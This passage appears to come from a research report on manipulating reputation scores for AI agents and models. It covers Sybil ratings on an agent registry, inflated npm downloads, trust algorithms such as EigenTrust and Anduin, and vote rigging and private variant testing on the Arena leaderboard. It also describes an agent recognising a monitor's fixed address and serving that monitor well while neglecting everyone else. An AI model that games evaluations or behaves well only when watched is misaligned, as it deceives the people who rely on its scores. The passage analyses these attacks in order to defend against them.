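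An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two more, and one with 20 such ratings needs ten. Most agents have few ratings, so the median agent needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. These figures cover tags that raters seemed to use as scores out of 100.

Each rating costs only gas, so the median cost of pushing an agent over the threshold was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Lowering a score is just as cheap, because the registry accepts very large positive and negative values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

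Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of manipulation there. This is a rough measure of the gain, since a cheat could take more or less than an agent's past income. Seventy cents gives few people much reason to cheat, but faking a rating costs no more when an agent handles larger sums. As *AgentValve* (2026) points out, a buyer's agent that turns such a score directly into a payment decision can put any sum at risk, because nothing in the registry limits the amount.

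### How researchers identified the suspicious raters

To measure manipulation, Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's wallet back to the address that first funded it, then to the address that funded that one, and so on. This works because a new wallet needs currency for gas. They grouped wallets with the same original funding source and flagged them as Sybil. They also linked groups across the three blockchains when the same address funded wallets on more than one.

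| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row matters most to a buyer. Removing the flagged records would leave nearly seven in eight rated agents on Base without a score.

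Wallets can also share a source of money for innocent reasons. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues left out funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but an exchange's paying wallet is often an ordinary one, and they don't discuss this case. Their method could therefore group strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange, or who received a little money for gas from the same platform when they joined. They did not test the method on wallets with known owners, so we don't know how often it is wrong.

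The rule can also miss manipulation, because a careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different source, and because it excludes wallets that a smart contract funded. The researchers found the clearest case on Base only by tracing a contract back to its operator. That operator had funded 80 wallets, and each gave ten perfect ratings to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then stopped sending transactions.

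The 73.5% figure for Ethereum is the most doubtful of the three. The roughly 450 flagged raters there wrote fewer than three records each, which fits throwaway wallets but also ordinary people who rated an agent or two. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback there, on just 312 agents. It's hard to believe that these were 20 independent customers. Even if many individual flags were wrong, feedback on the two blockchains other than Ethereum would still be concentrated.

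A flagged record may still be honest. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. People who wanted to promote these agents would not have lowered their scores. Some of the activity may be automated monitoring. In Liu's data on the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, one address filed 645 of the 980 records, almost all under tags for trust and for whether the agent was responding. Liu attributes most early feedback to a few such monitors. A monitor that files everything from one address is easy to recognise and can be useful, but its records are misleading if a reader mistakes them for the opinions of hundreds of customers.

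Other evidence doesn't depend on the flags. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file describing what they did or how to reach them, so it is unclear what a customer could have been rating. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no ratings by 9 June. Much of what agents do happens outside the blockchain, so some of these agents may have satisfied customers who never left a rating.

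### Inflated download counts

Some reputation signals involve no opinion. Developers often check a software package's download count before choosing it, and sites that host AI models show these counts too. Leaderboards count votes for models in a similar way. A download usually isn't tied to a named person, so it is even harder to trace than a rating from a wallet.

The security company JFrog spent six months following an operation that exploited this on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), from the reputation-data company Reput.io, summarises JFrog's findings. The attackers published about two dozen packages that posed as mathematics and finance tools and displayed a combined total of more than 370 million downloads. Almost none came from real people, because the attackers had set up disposable projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that repeatedly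 reinstalled the packages.

The packages were malicious. Another security company, Checkmarx, examined one called `indexed-btree`, whose name resembled that of the genuine tool `sorted-btree`. Many scanners look for bad behaviour during installation, but this package did nothing suspicious until the developer's program used it. The attackers stole about a quarter of a million euros in cryptocurrency before the packages were removed from npm.

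The counter accurately recorded downloads, but developers read it as the number of people who had chosen the package. A site can bring the count closer to that number by counting each account or network once, excluding automated systems that reinstall the same package every day, and showing how many established projects use the package. Attackers could then create more accounts, so this would work only as well as the site's identity checks.

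### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies solves part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it helps with | How people can still cheat | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a paid transaction | Ratings from people who never bought anything | Staged or refunded purchases | Free users have no say |
| Ratings revealed together | Retaliation and exchanged compliments | Agreeing on ratings in advance | A delay before ratings appear |
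| Audits of a random sample | Bought ratings and silence | Accepting the risk, then starting again | Time, and some loss of privacy |
| Measured outcomes | Inflation and biased opinions | Behaving well only when watched | Little, if the measurement is accurate |

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require proof of an interaction with the agent. Such proof is currently optional, and between 98.7% and 100% of records on each blockchain link to neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the type of payment agents there commonly use. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but the figure should be much higher if most raters were paying customers.

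Even a real payment may not prove that a rating is genuine. On Base, 770 records included a declared proof of payment, and the researchers flagged 713 of them. They also matched 669 of the 770 to actual payments, so at least 612 of the flagged records were matched to real payments. The raters may have staged purchases or copied the details of someone else's payment. Or they may have been genuine customers whose wallets a platform had funded, in which case the flags are wrong. To rule out copied payments, the registry would have to check that the rater's own wallet had paid that agent before the rating.

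This check would still not catch staged purchases, and how much it deters them depends on how much money the cheat loses. An Amazon seller who stages a sale gives away a product and pays Amazon's fees. An agent's owner who buys from their own agent gets the price back and has almost nothing to deliver. If the agent charges $1 a task and the marketplace takes 2%, a hundred staged sales cost $2 plus gas. Giving larger payments more weight doesn't help much, because a staged payment of $10,000 would cost only $200.

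Revealing both ratings at the same time suits markets where the two sides rate each other, which may include markets where AI agents trade with each other. On a public blockchain, each side could first publish a cryptographic digest of its rating, which fixes the rating without revealing it, and disclose the rating once both digests are in. A party that regrets its rating could refuse to disclose it, so the registry would need to hold a deposit from each side until that side discloses. This method doesn't prevent one person from buying ratings or writing them under several names.

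Random audits can catch bought ratings. If a marketplace investigates 1% of ratings and recognises a fake half the time, each fake has a 0.5% chance of exposure. When a fake rating is worth $5 to the seller, the penalty has to exceed $1,000 to make buying it unprofitable. A seller who buys 100 fakes has a 39% chance of at least one exposure. But sellers can whitewash by abandoning a penalised account and opening a new one, so they lose at most the value of the account and any deposit. The marketplace can use its auditors better by checking more of the ratings that would push someone past an important threshold.

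A random sample also corrects for customers who don't normally leave ratings, provided the people sampled respond. To encourage them, a marketplace can pay randomly chosen customers a small amount for a report, whatever they write. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2023) found that when Airbnb offered guests a coupon to review listings that had no reviews, it received more reviews, and they were more negative on average. As in the earlier experiment, this did not lead guests to make better choices.

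The provider's automated filters do most of the rating of user accounts, and staff can check the filters by reading a random sample of the requests they did not flag. If staff read 1,000 of these and find two cases of misuse, misuse probably makes up between about 0.02% and 0.7% of unflagged requests. This range is wide, but without a sample the provider has no estimate. Staff can also check a sample of flagged requests to see how often the flags are wrong.

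Measured outcomes aren't distorted by a rater's politeness, fear or laziness. A marketplace can record whether an agent answered, whether its code passed the customer's tests, whether the parcel arrived and whether the customer asked for a refund. Whoever takes the measurement must be independent of the agent's owner, and the agent must not be able to recognise the test. If a monitor always checks from the same address, as the one in Liu's data did, an agent can answer it promptly and neglect everyone else. Monitors can avoid this by posing as ordinary customers, using different wallets and realistic tasks.

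Measurements also cover only what somebody thought to measure. A log can show that a travel agent booked the right flight for the agreed price, but not that it sold the customer's plans to an advertiser. Customers may notice such things months later, if at all, so a marketplace that relies on measurements still needs to let people report what the measurements miss.

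## Combining ratings into a score

The simplest way to combine reports into a score is to average them, which gives r/(r + s) for r good and s bad reports. A seller with a single good report then scores 100% and ranks above a seller with 98 good reports and two bad ones.

### The Beta score

The Beta score corrects this by adding two imaginary reports, one good and one bad:

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

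The seller with one report now scores 67% and the experienced seller 97%. A seller with no reports, and so no average, scores 50%.

The formula assumes that every seller has a hidden probability p of treating a customer well, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any reports arrive. After r good and s bad reports, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, which gives a Beta distribution. The score is the mean of this distribution, and is therefore our best estimate of the chance that the next customer will be treated well.

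A single good report shouldn't move the estimate far, because a seller who cheats two customers in five would still get one 60% of the time. More reports narrow the range of plausible values. The standard deviation of p, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is 24 percentage points after one good report and under 2 after 98 good reports and two bad ones.

A starting score of one half doesn't suit every site. If 95% of sales on a site go well, the designer can use 19 imaginary good reports and one bad one, so that newcomers start at 95%. But a seller with 100 good and 20 bad reports would then score 85% and could gain ten points by whitewashing. With a starting score of one half, the same seller would score 83% and drop to 50% by starting again. The older system Sporas, which Prost reviews, starts newcomers at the lowest possible score, so a new name never raises a seller's score.

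Neither the average nor the Beta score accounts for who wrote the reports, so cheap fake ratings like those on Base can inflate either.

### How EigenTrust weights the raters

One remedy is to give more weight to reports from raters with good scores. This is circular, because each rater's score depends on the scores of other raters. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, found a practical way to handle this circularity. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers answered requests with decoy files.

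Each peer first rates every other peer from its own experience, subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones and replacing any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that its trust in all the others adds up to 1. Without this normalisation, a malicious peer could give its friends as much trust as it liked. The drawback is that a peer with a terrible record looks the same as a stranger, since both get zero.

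The algorithm then gives every peer the same provisional score and updates it by the rule

t_k = c_1k t_1 + c_2k t_2 + … + c_nk t_n,

where t_k is the score of peer k and c_jk is the share of its trust that peer j gives to peer k. Each peer hands its current score to the peers it trusts, in proportion to its trust in them, and the total it receives becomes its next score. The algorithm repeats this until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. Google's PageRank ranked web pages by a similar calculation on the links between them.

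A peer's score is the share of time that a walker would spend there while moving through the network, choosing each next peer according to the current peer's trust. A group of colluders who trust only one another traps the walker, who can enter the group but never leave.

To get the walker out, Kamvar and colleagues add a small set of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. At each step, the walker jumps back to one of them with probability a. The rule becomes

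t_k = (1 − a)(c_1k t_1 + … + c_nk t_n) + a p_k,

where the p values divide 1 equally among the pre-trusted peers and are zero for everyone else. If a peer trusts nobody, the algorithm passes its trust to the pre-trusted peers.

### Four peers, two of them colluding

Suppose A and B share genuine files, while C and D collude and declare complete trust in each other. B trusts only A. A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to C, because C once sent A a genuine file.

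Without a pre-trusted set, all four peers start at 25%. In the first round, A receives B's 25%, and B receives nine tenths of A's score, or 22.5%. C receives the other tenth, which it earned with one good download, plus all of D's score, for 27.5%. D receives C's 25%. The colluders now hold 52.5%. They hold about 70% after ten rounds and 96% after fifty, and in the end C and D have half each and the honest peers have nothing.

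The table compares this result with three others. In the last column, C has no partner and trusts nobody.

| Peer | No pre-trusted peer | A pre-trusted, a = 0.2 | A pre-trusted, a = 0.5 | A pre-trusted, a = 0.2, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 47% | 65% | 56% |
| B | 0% | 34% | 29% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| D | 50% | 8% | 2% | – |

Making A a pre-trusted peer with a = 0.2 cuts the colluders' share from 100% to 19%. Raising a to 0.5 cuts it to 6%, but B's score falls to less than half of A's, although B is just as honest. As the designer gives more weight to the pre-trusted set, the score increasingly measures closeness to that set. If the designer picks C by mistake, C and D again receive 100% of the score.

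The last column shows a remaining weakness. If D is a Sybil identity that C created, then one free identity raised C's score from 4% to 10%. C still ranks below A and B here, but in a larger network it could overtake honest peers who have few customers.

### The simulations of 2003

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network modelled on early-2000s Gnutella, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. A typical run had about a hundred peers, three of them pre-trusted. When malicious peers made up 40% of the network and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, who passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

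Other strategies worked better for the attackers. Attackers that sent genuine files half of the time kept enough trust to make 28% of all downloads fake. They were more efficient when they split the work, with some peers sending only genuine files and giving all their trust to partners that sent only fakes. That group had to supply about 400 genuine files to get 5,000 fake ones accepted, while peers that mixed the two had to supply more than 1,000. The peers giving the trust never send a bad file, so the peers that download from them have no reason to distrust them. This violates EigenTrust's assumption that a peer that provides good service also gives honest reports.

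The simulations also assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. In the full design, several other peers calculate each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group that controls more than 40% of the network could falsify the results.

Kamvar and colleagues discuss two further attacks without simulating them. To give newcomers a chance, the system sends 10% of requests to peers with a score of zero. An attacker with thousands of disposable identities could fill this pool, send fakes with no reputation to lose, and crowd out honest newcomers. They suggest making identities harder to obtain.

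EigenTrust does not address the other attack, in which a peer sends one infected file in every hundred and genuine files otherwise. Any score that averages conduct has this problem. An AI user with 10,000 harmless requests and one serious attempt to get help with a weapon would have a Beta score of 99.98%. A provider should act on severe incidents directly and use the average only for minor ones.

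### Why no symmetric rule is sybilproof

A scoring rule is sybilproof if nobody can gain by adding identities they control. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports, so that swapping two parties' names and reports swaps their scores. The average, the Beta score and EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers are all symmetric. Designers like symmetry because it seems fair that nobody starts with an advantage.

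Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no non-trivial symmetric rule is sybilproof. A trivial rule gives everybody the same score, which makes it impossible to manipulate but also useless.

The reason is that an attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose C wants to outrank A in the example above. C creates four identities, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and has them file the same reports about one another that the original four filed. The network now consists of two identical halves with no reports between them. A symmetric rule has to give A and A′ the same score because they occupy the same position in the same pattern. C controls A′ and can now do business under a name that scores as well as the best honest peer. This works in a network of any size and with any symmetric formula.

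Copying can be affordable. On Base, refiling all 122,798 feedback records under new names would cost about $330 in gas, at $0.0027 each, plus the fees for registering the copied agents. The attacker usually doesn't need a full copy. According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

A designer can get around the theorem in two ways. One is to make identities hard to obtain, which brings back Douceur's problem of needing an authority. The other is to give up symmetry and let the score depend on who somebody is, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers. But the example of C and D shows that asymmetry alone isn't enough, since C still gained from its extra identity.

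### Measuring trust as a flow from one party

A score can also depend on who is asking. Each report is like a pipe whose capacity is the number of good dealings it records. A stranger's score is the maximum flow, which is the most water that could run from the asker to the stranger through all the pipes at once.

Suppose A has had nine good downloads from B and one from C. B then scores at least 9. C scores 1, and so does D if C has vouched for it. C can claim a thousand good downloads from D or create a hundred more identities, but all trust from A has to pass through A's single report about C. In general, none of an attacker's identities can score more than the total trust that honest parties have placed in all of them together. The copied network scores zero because no chain of reports leads from A to it.

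The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the scores in A's view are computed by treating A differently from everyone else. An attacker can copy A's reports but can't make A start its search from the copy.

This protection is limited because A calculates each flow separately. Each of C's hundred identities may score 1, so A could lose a little to every one of them. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a vote-counting system that addresses this by working from one collector's viewpoint and limiting the total. With high probability, it counts no more fake votes than there are trust links between honest users and the attacker. A leaderboard that ranks AI models by votes could use the same idea if its voters had some record of trusting one another.

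An attacker can also use extra identities to lower rivals' scores. Suppose A gives a trust of 5 to X and 3 to Y, and X gives 4 to Y. Then X scores 5 and Y scores 7, of which 4 arrives through X. If X withdraws its report about Y and files it from a new identity that nobody trusts, Y drops to 3 and X takes the lead with its own score unchanged. Loiseau therefore distinguishes rules under which Sybil identities can't raise a party's score from rules under which they can't improve its rank either. Maximum flow stops them from raising a party's score but not from improving its rank.

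PathRank, another rule in Loiseau's lectures, has both properties. It ranks a stranger by the shortest chain of trust from A, the party asking. Extra identities can't shorten the chain to X, and anybody whose shortest chain runs through X already ranks below X. But PathRank ignores how many people agree. A seller recommended by ten of A's friends ranks no higher than a seller with one recommendation of the same strength.

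### Anduin and payments between agents

The most detailed recent test of flow-based scores, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses payments between AI agents made through x402, a protocol that lets software buy online services. A website responds to a request with a price, and the buyer's program repeats the request with a signed payment. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, the researchers recorded 66 million payments on 16 blockchains, from about 163,000 buyers to about 50,000 sellers. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

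Hardly anybody rates a one-cent purchase, so Anduin uses payments in place of ratings. To recommend a new seller, it starts from the sellers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, called co-users, and looks at where else the co-users spend money. The new seller's score is the flow from the buyer through those sellers and co-users to the new seller, with the dollars spent at each step as that step's capacity.

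Suppose a buyer has spent $4 with a familiar seller. One co-user has spent $8 with that seller and $8 with a new one, and another co-user has spent $1 with each. The strict version of Anduin gives the new seller a score of 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits the flow. This is secure, but it gives many sellers the same score. A looser version calculates a separate flow for each co-user and adds them, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. An amplified version multiplies the buyer's capacity by the number of co-users who also pay the new seller, here two, and lets them share the total, which gives 8.

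An attacker can still stage purchases with fake buyers for little more than the transaction fees. But these buyers count only if they also pay the sellers the real buyer uses, whom the attacker doesn't control. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars with those sellers can't get a score above m in any of the three versions, however many identities they create.

They then tested whether the scores were useful by calculating them from the 90 days before 21 June and looking at which new seller each buyer paid in the following 30 days. Only 813 of about 137,000 buyers could be included, because the others didn't return in time or didn't try a new seller with at least two customers. To find what an attack would cost, they inserted a fake seller and calculated the least money that would put it at the top of all 813 buyers' lists, or among the first 25 names.

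| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's real choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' total spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, flow per co-user | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

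Counting co-users is the standard similarity rule, the kind of method behind "customers who bought this also bought" lists. The amplified version of Anduin predicts purchases about as well as co-user counting, with a gap of three buyers, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent.

The 20% applies only to first place on every list. A place in the top 25, out of an average of 381 candidates, costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending, which is 11 times as much as under the similarity rule. An attacker can also target particular buyers. First place on the list of the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291, or 2.3% of that spending, compared with $1.86 under the similarity rule. An attacker who won even a modest part of this buyer's future business would recover the $291.

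### What the Anduin test leaves out

The attack was a calculation on past data, and no marketplace has yet faced real attackers with these scores in place. Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by selling the buyer something useful first, which would seriously weaken the two looser versions of the score. If the buyer has spent $1 with a seller the attacker owns, each fake buyer can pay $1 to that seller and $1 to the fake service. Both dollars return to the attacker, who loses only two fees of about 1.7 cents each. A hundred fake buyers would add $100 to the score under the looser versions for about $3.40 in fees, but at most $1 under the strict version.

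The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service, which is untrue in a build-and-exploit attack. An attacker who needs the services that the fake buyers purchase from real sellers, or can resell them, pays less than the calculated cost.

Another difficulty is that the test measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers do next, not whether they were satisfied. A payment proves only that a buyer was willing to try a service. Repeat payments are better evidence, but 51% of the buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them. Prediction accuracy rose from 22.8% to 25.5% when the researchers counted the different days on which a buyer returned. Counting days would also force an attacker to wait, but the researchers couldn't put a price on waiting and left it out of the attack calculation.

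The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle benefits if buyers trust agents that sell through such payments and if reputations come to be based on payment records. The researchers publish the costs at which their method fails, and outsiders can repeat the calculation because the blockchains are public, but nobody outside the company has yet reported doing so.

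### One public score or many personal ones

A marketplace can show everyone the same score or calculate a different one for each reader. A public score helps people who have no history of their own, and the rated party can look it up and object to a mistake. It also lets a buyer, an insurer and a regulator discuss the same number. However, Cheng and Friedman's theorem implies that a public score can withstand fake accounts only if its designer makes identities hard to create or chooses some parties to trust from the start.

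*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a public ranking of AI agents that resembles PageRank and combines how often others choose an agent with how well it performs. Agents that hire others report summaries of the results. Reports from agents with verified accounts or money at stake count for more, new identities gain influence gradually, and the marketplace audits between 1% and 5% of the records at random. The ranking formula depends on checks outside it, and if those fail, it does not stop a ring of fake agents from hiring one another. Krishanamachari and Rajesh have tested the ranking only in simulations.

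Prost proposes another defence for public scores, which is to score each participant by their lowest signal. Most systems that combine several signals, such as customer ratings and audit results, take a weighted average, so an attacker can make up for a poor signal by inflating one that is easier to manipulate. In Prost's simulations, fake identities and collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation. However, the ranking of honest users also reflected their quality less accurately, because one weak signal could hold back a good participant.

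Personal scores don't require users to agree about whom to trust, and they work better when users disagree. Prost cites Massa and Avesani's finding that many users of the review site Epinions were trusted by some people and distrusted by others. A single average describes neither group's experience. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, even when the groups have incompatible tastes.

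Anduin's personal scores have limited coverage. A buyer with no purchases sees no scores, and a seller with no link to the buyer's circle has no score for that buyer. Even the 813 active buyers in the test had scores for only about 380 new sellers on average, roughly a tenth of those with two or more customers. With 15 days of history instead of 90, the seller that the buyer chose next was missing from the list in 30% of cases instead of 9%. Personal scores may also keep buyers inside a circle of similar customers and never show them a better seller outside it.

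Large flows also take time to calculate, as Traupman noted in 2007. Anduin limits the work by looking only three steps from the buyer, which is part of why it covers so few strangers.

Public and personal scores can work together if the size of the risk decides which one applies. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a vetted list of sellers, which is a public judgement with an accountable author. As the buyer's own record grows, personal scores can take over. Bazaar, an earlier system they build on, classed a purchase as risky if its price was higher than the flow between buyer and seller. Under this rule, an agent with a few cents of history could follow a public score for one-cent purchases, but would need a human's approval or a much longer record before it sent $500 to a stranger.

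## Scoring models and the companies that provide them

Models and their providers have three kinds of public scores. Leaderboards such as Arena rank models by the votes of visitors who compare two answers. Developers and testing firms publish test results. Nonprofits and universities publish scorecards in which experts grade companies on their conduct or openness. People often cite a high score of one kind as a reason for general trust, although votes and tests don't measure how a company behaves.

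### How votes become a ranking

Arena started in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and derives the chance of a win from the gap between two scores. On Arena's scale, the chance that A beats B is

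1/(1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 17 points means winning 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. A program searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely.

This method can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the votes between them. However, every vote also shifts the standing of models that were not in it. The method also assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample.

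### Private testing at Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the sample was unfair. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels. These companies could then publish only the score of the variant they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

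A company with more variants also receives more of the visitors' prompts, which it can train on. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model with and without it. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model hardly improved on other tasks.

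Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few comparisons. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that Arena had tested nine Cohere variants that year. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

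The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of comparisons, though their totals nearly match. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimate another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, which brings their total to 38.6%.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one.

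### How far noise alone lifts the best of ten

A provider might test ten equally good variants, each against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already settled. After *n* votes on a variant, the standard deviation of its win rate is 0.5/√*n*. Near an even match, each point of score changes the chance of winning by 0.144 percentage points, so the standard deviation of the score is about 347/√*n* points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

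The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The provider can therefore expect its published score to be 17 points too high, even though its variants are all equally good. The table shows the average lift in points for other numbers of variants and votes.

| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
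| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

LMArena's own simulation on real Arena data gave a lift of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues report much larger but inconsistent gains, about 100 points for ten variants in their summary and about 50 for twenty in their detailed account. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that such a result depends entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. A lift of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the noise after 1,000 votes, so noise alone cannot explain it. Even a 17-point gain, however, can move a model up several places where scores are close.

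Real variants also differ in quality. If the true scores vary by as much as the noise does, the highest scorer of ten will look about 24 points better than the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. Arena thinks part of a benchmark's job is to help a provider find its best model. This is reasonable if the chosen variant is better in general, but voters may simply like its style.

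New votes correct the part of the lift that is noise. If the chosen variant keeps its 1,000 test votes and collects 2,000 more after release, the average lift falls from 17 points to about 6. If Arena discards the test votes, the lift disappears.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the new rules

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users who found it no better than models ranked below it. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this was probably because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a statement in which Arena faulted Meta for not making clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons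 and added the downloadable version to the site. New votes would not have corrected the score, because voters did prefer the customised model, but people who chose Maverick for its rank got a different version from the one that had earned it.

Arena's rules have since become stricter. Its policy in force on 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants a public score for a model shortly before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the entry if the released model differs. A score needs at least 1,000 votes. If the provider tested the model anonymously, the score stays marked as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues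 had found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, while Arena listed only 47 as retired.

Arena has not adopted proposals to publish every variant's score or to limit each provider to about three variants at a time. Providers may still test as many variants as the system can handle, receive the results privately and withdraw those they dislike. A reader who sees a new model in first place cannot tell whether it was the provider's only entry or the best of thirty.

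### How many votes it takes to move a model

Outsiders can also change a model's ranking by voting dishonestly. First they have to work out which models wrote the answers, since Arena hides the names and filters out answers that reveal them. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found this surprisingly easy in *Leaderboard Hacking*. For open models, they measured the probability each model gave every word of an answer, which identified the writer with more than 80% precision. For closed models, they compared the answer with one they had requested from each candidate, and were right 40% to 50% of the time.

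*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the lowest-ranked model in the study up four places takes 381 votes, while moving the fifth-ranked model up four places takes 3,127, because leading models have collected more votes. An attacker who votes only when the target appears must go through many more comparisons. If 129 models appear equally often, each is in about one comparison in 65, so casting 381 votes takes nearly 25,000 comparisons. Arena can look for accounts or network addresses responsible for that much activity.

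An attacker can avoid most of this waiting by voting on other models too. If the target ranks just behind model B, the attacker can vote against B whenever it meets a weaker model, lowering B's score until the target overtakes it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this strategy on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank.

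Fleisig and colleagues simplified the method into a rule that needs no calculation, in which the attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the worse answer. On a public set of 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, adding at most 10,000 such votes lifted models by up to 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the scores after each vote lifted them by up to 20. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Arena now has far more votes than this data set, so the same gains would probably take more added votes there.

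Two other methods need no dishonest votes. One is to enter copies of a model that usually beats the target's rivals but loses to the target. Ten such copies moved one model from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. The other is to write prompts in a language the target handles unusually well, such as Korean, and then vote honestly. Arena lists only publicly available models, which makes it harder to enter copies, but it can't easily ban prompts in particular languages because it invites people to ask anything.

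### Test results

Test results are harder to rig in these ways because a test usually checks answers against a standard rather than relying on votes. But a developer can still train on the questions if it knows them, or test ten variants of a model and report only the best result.

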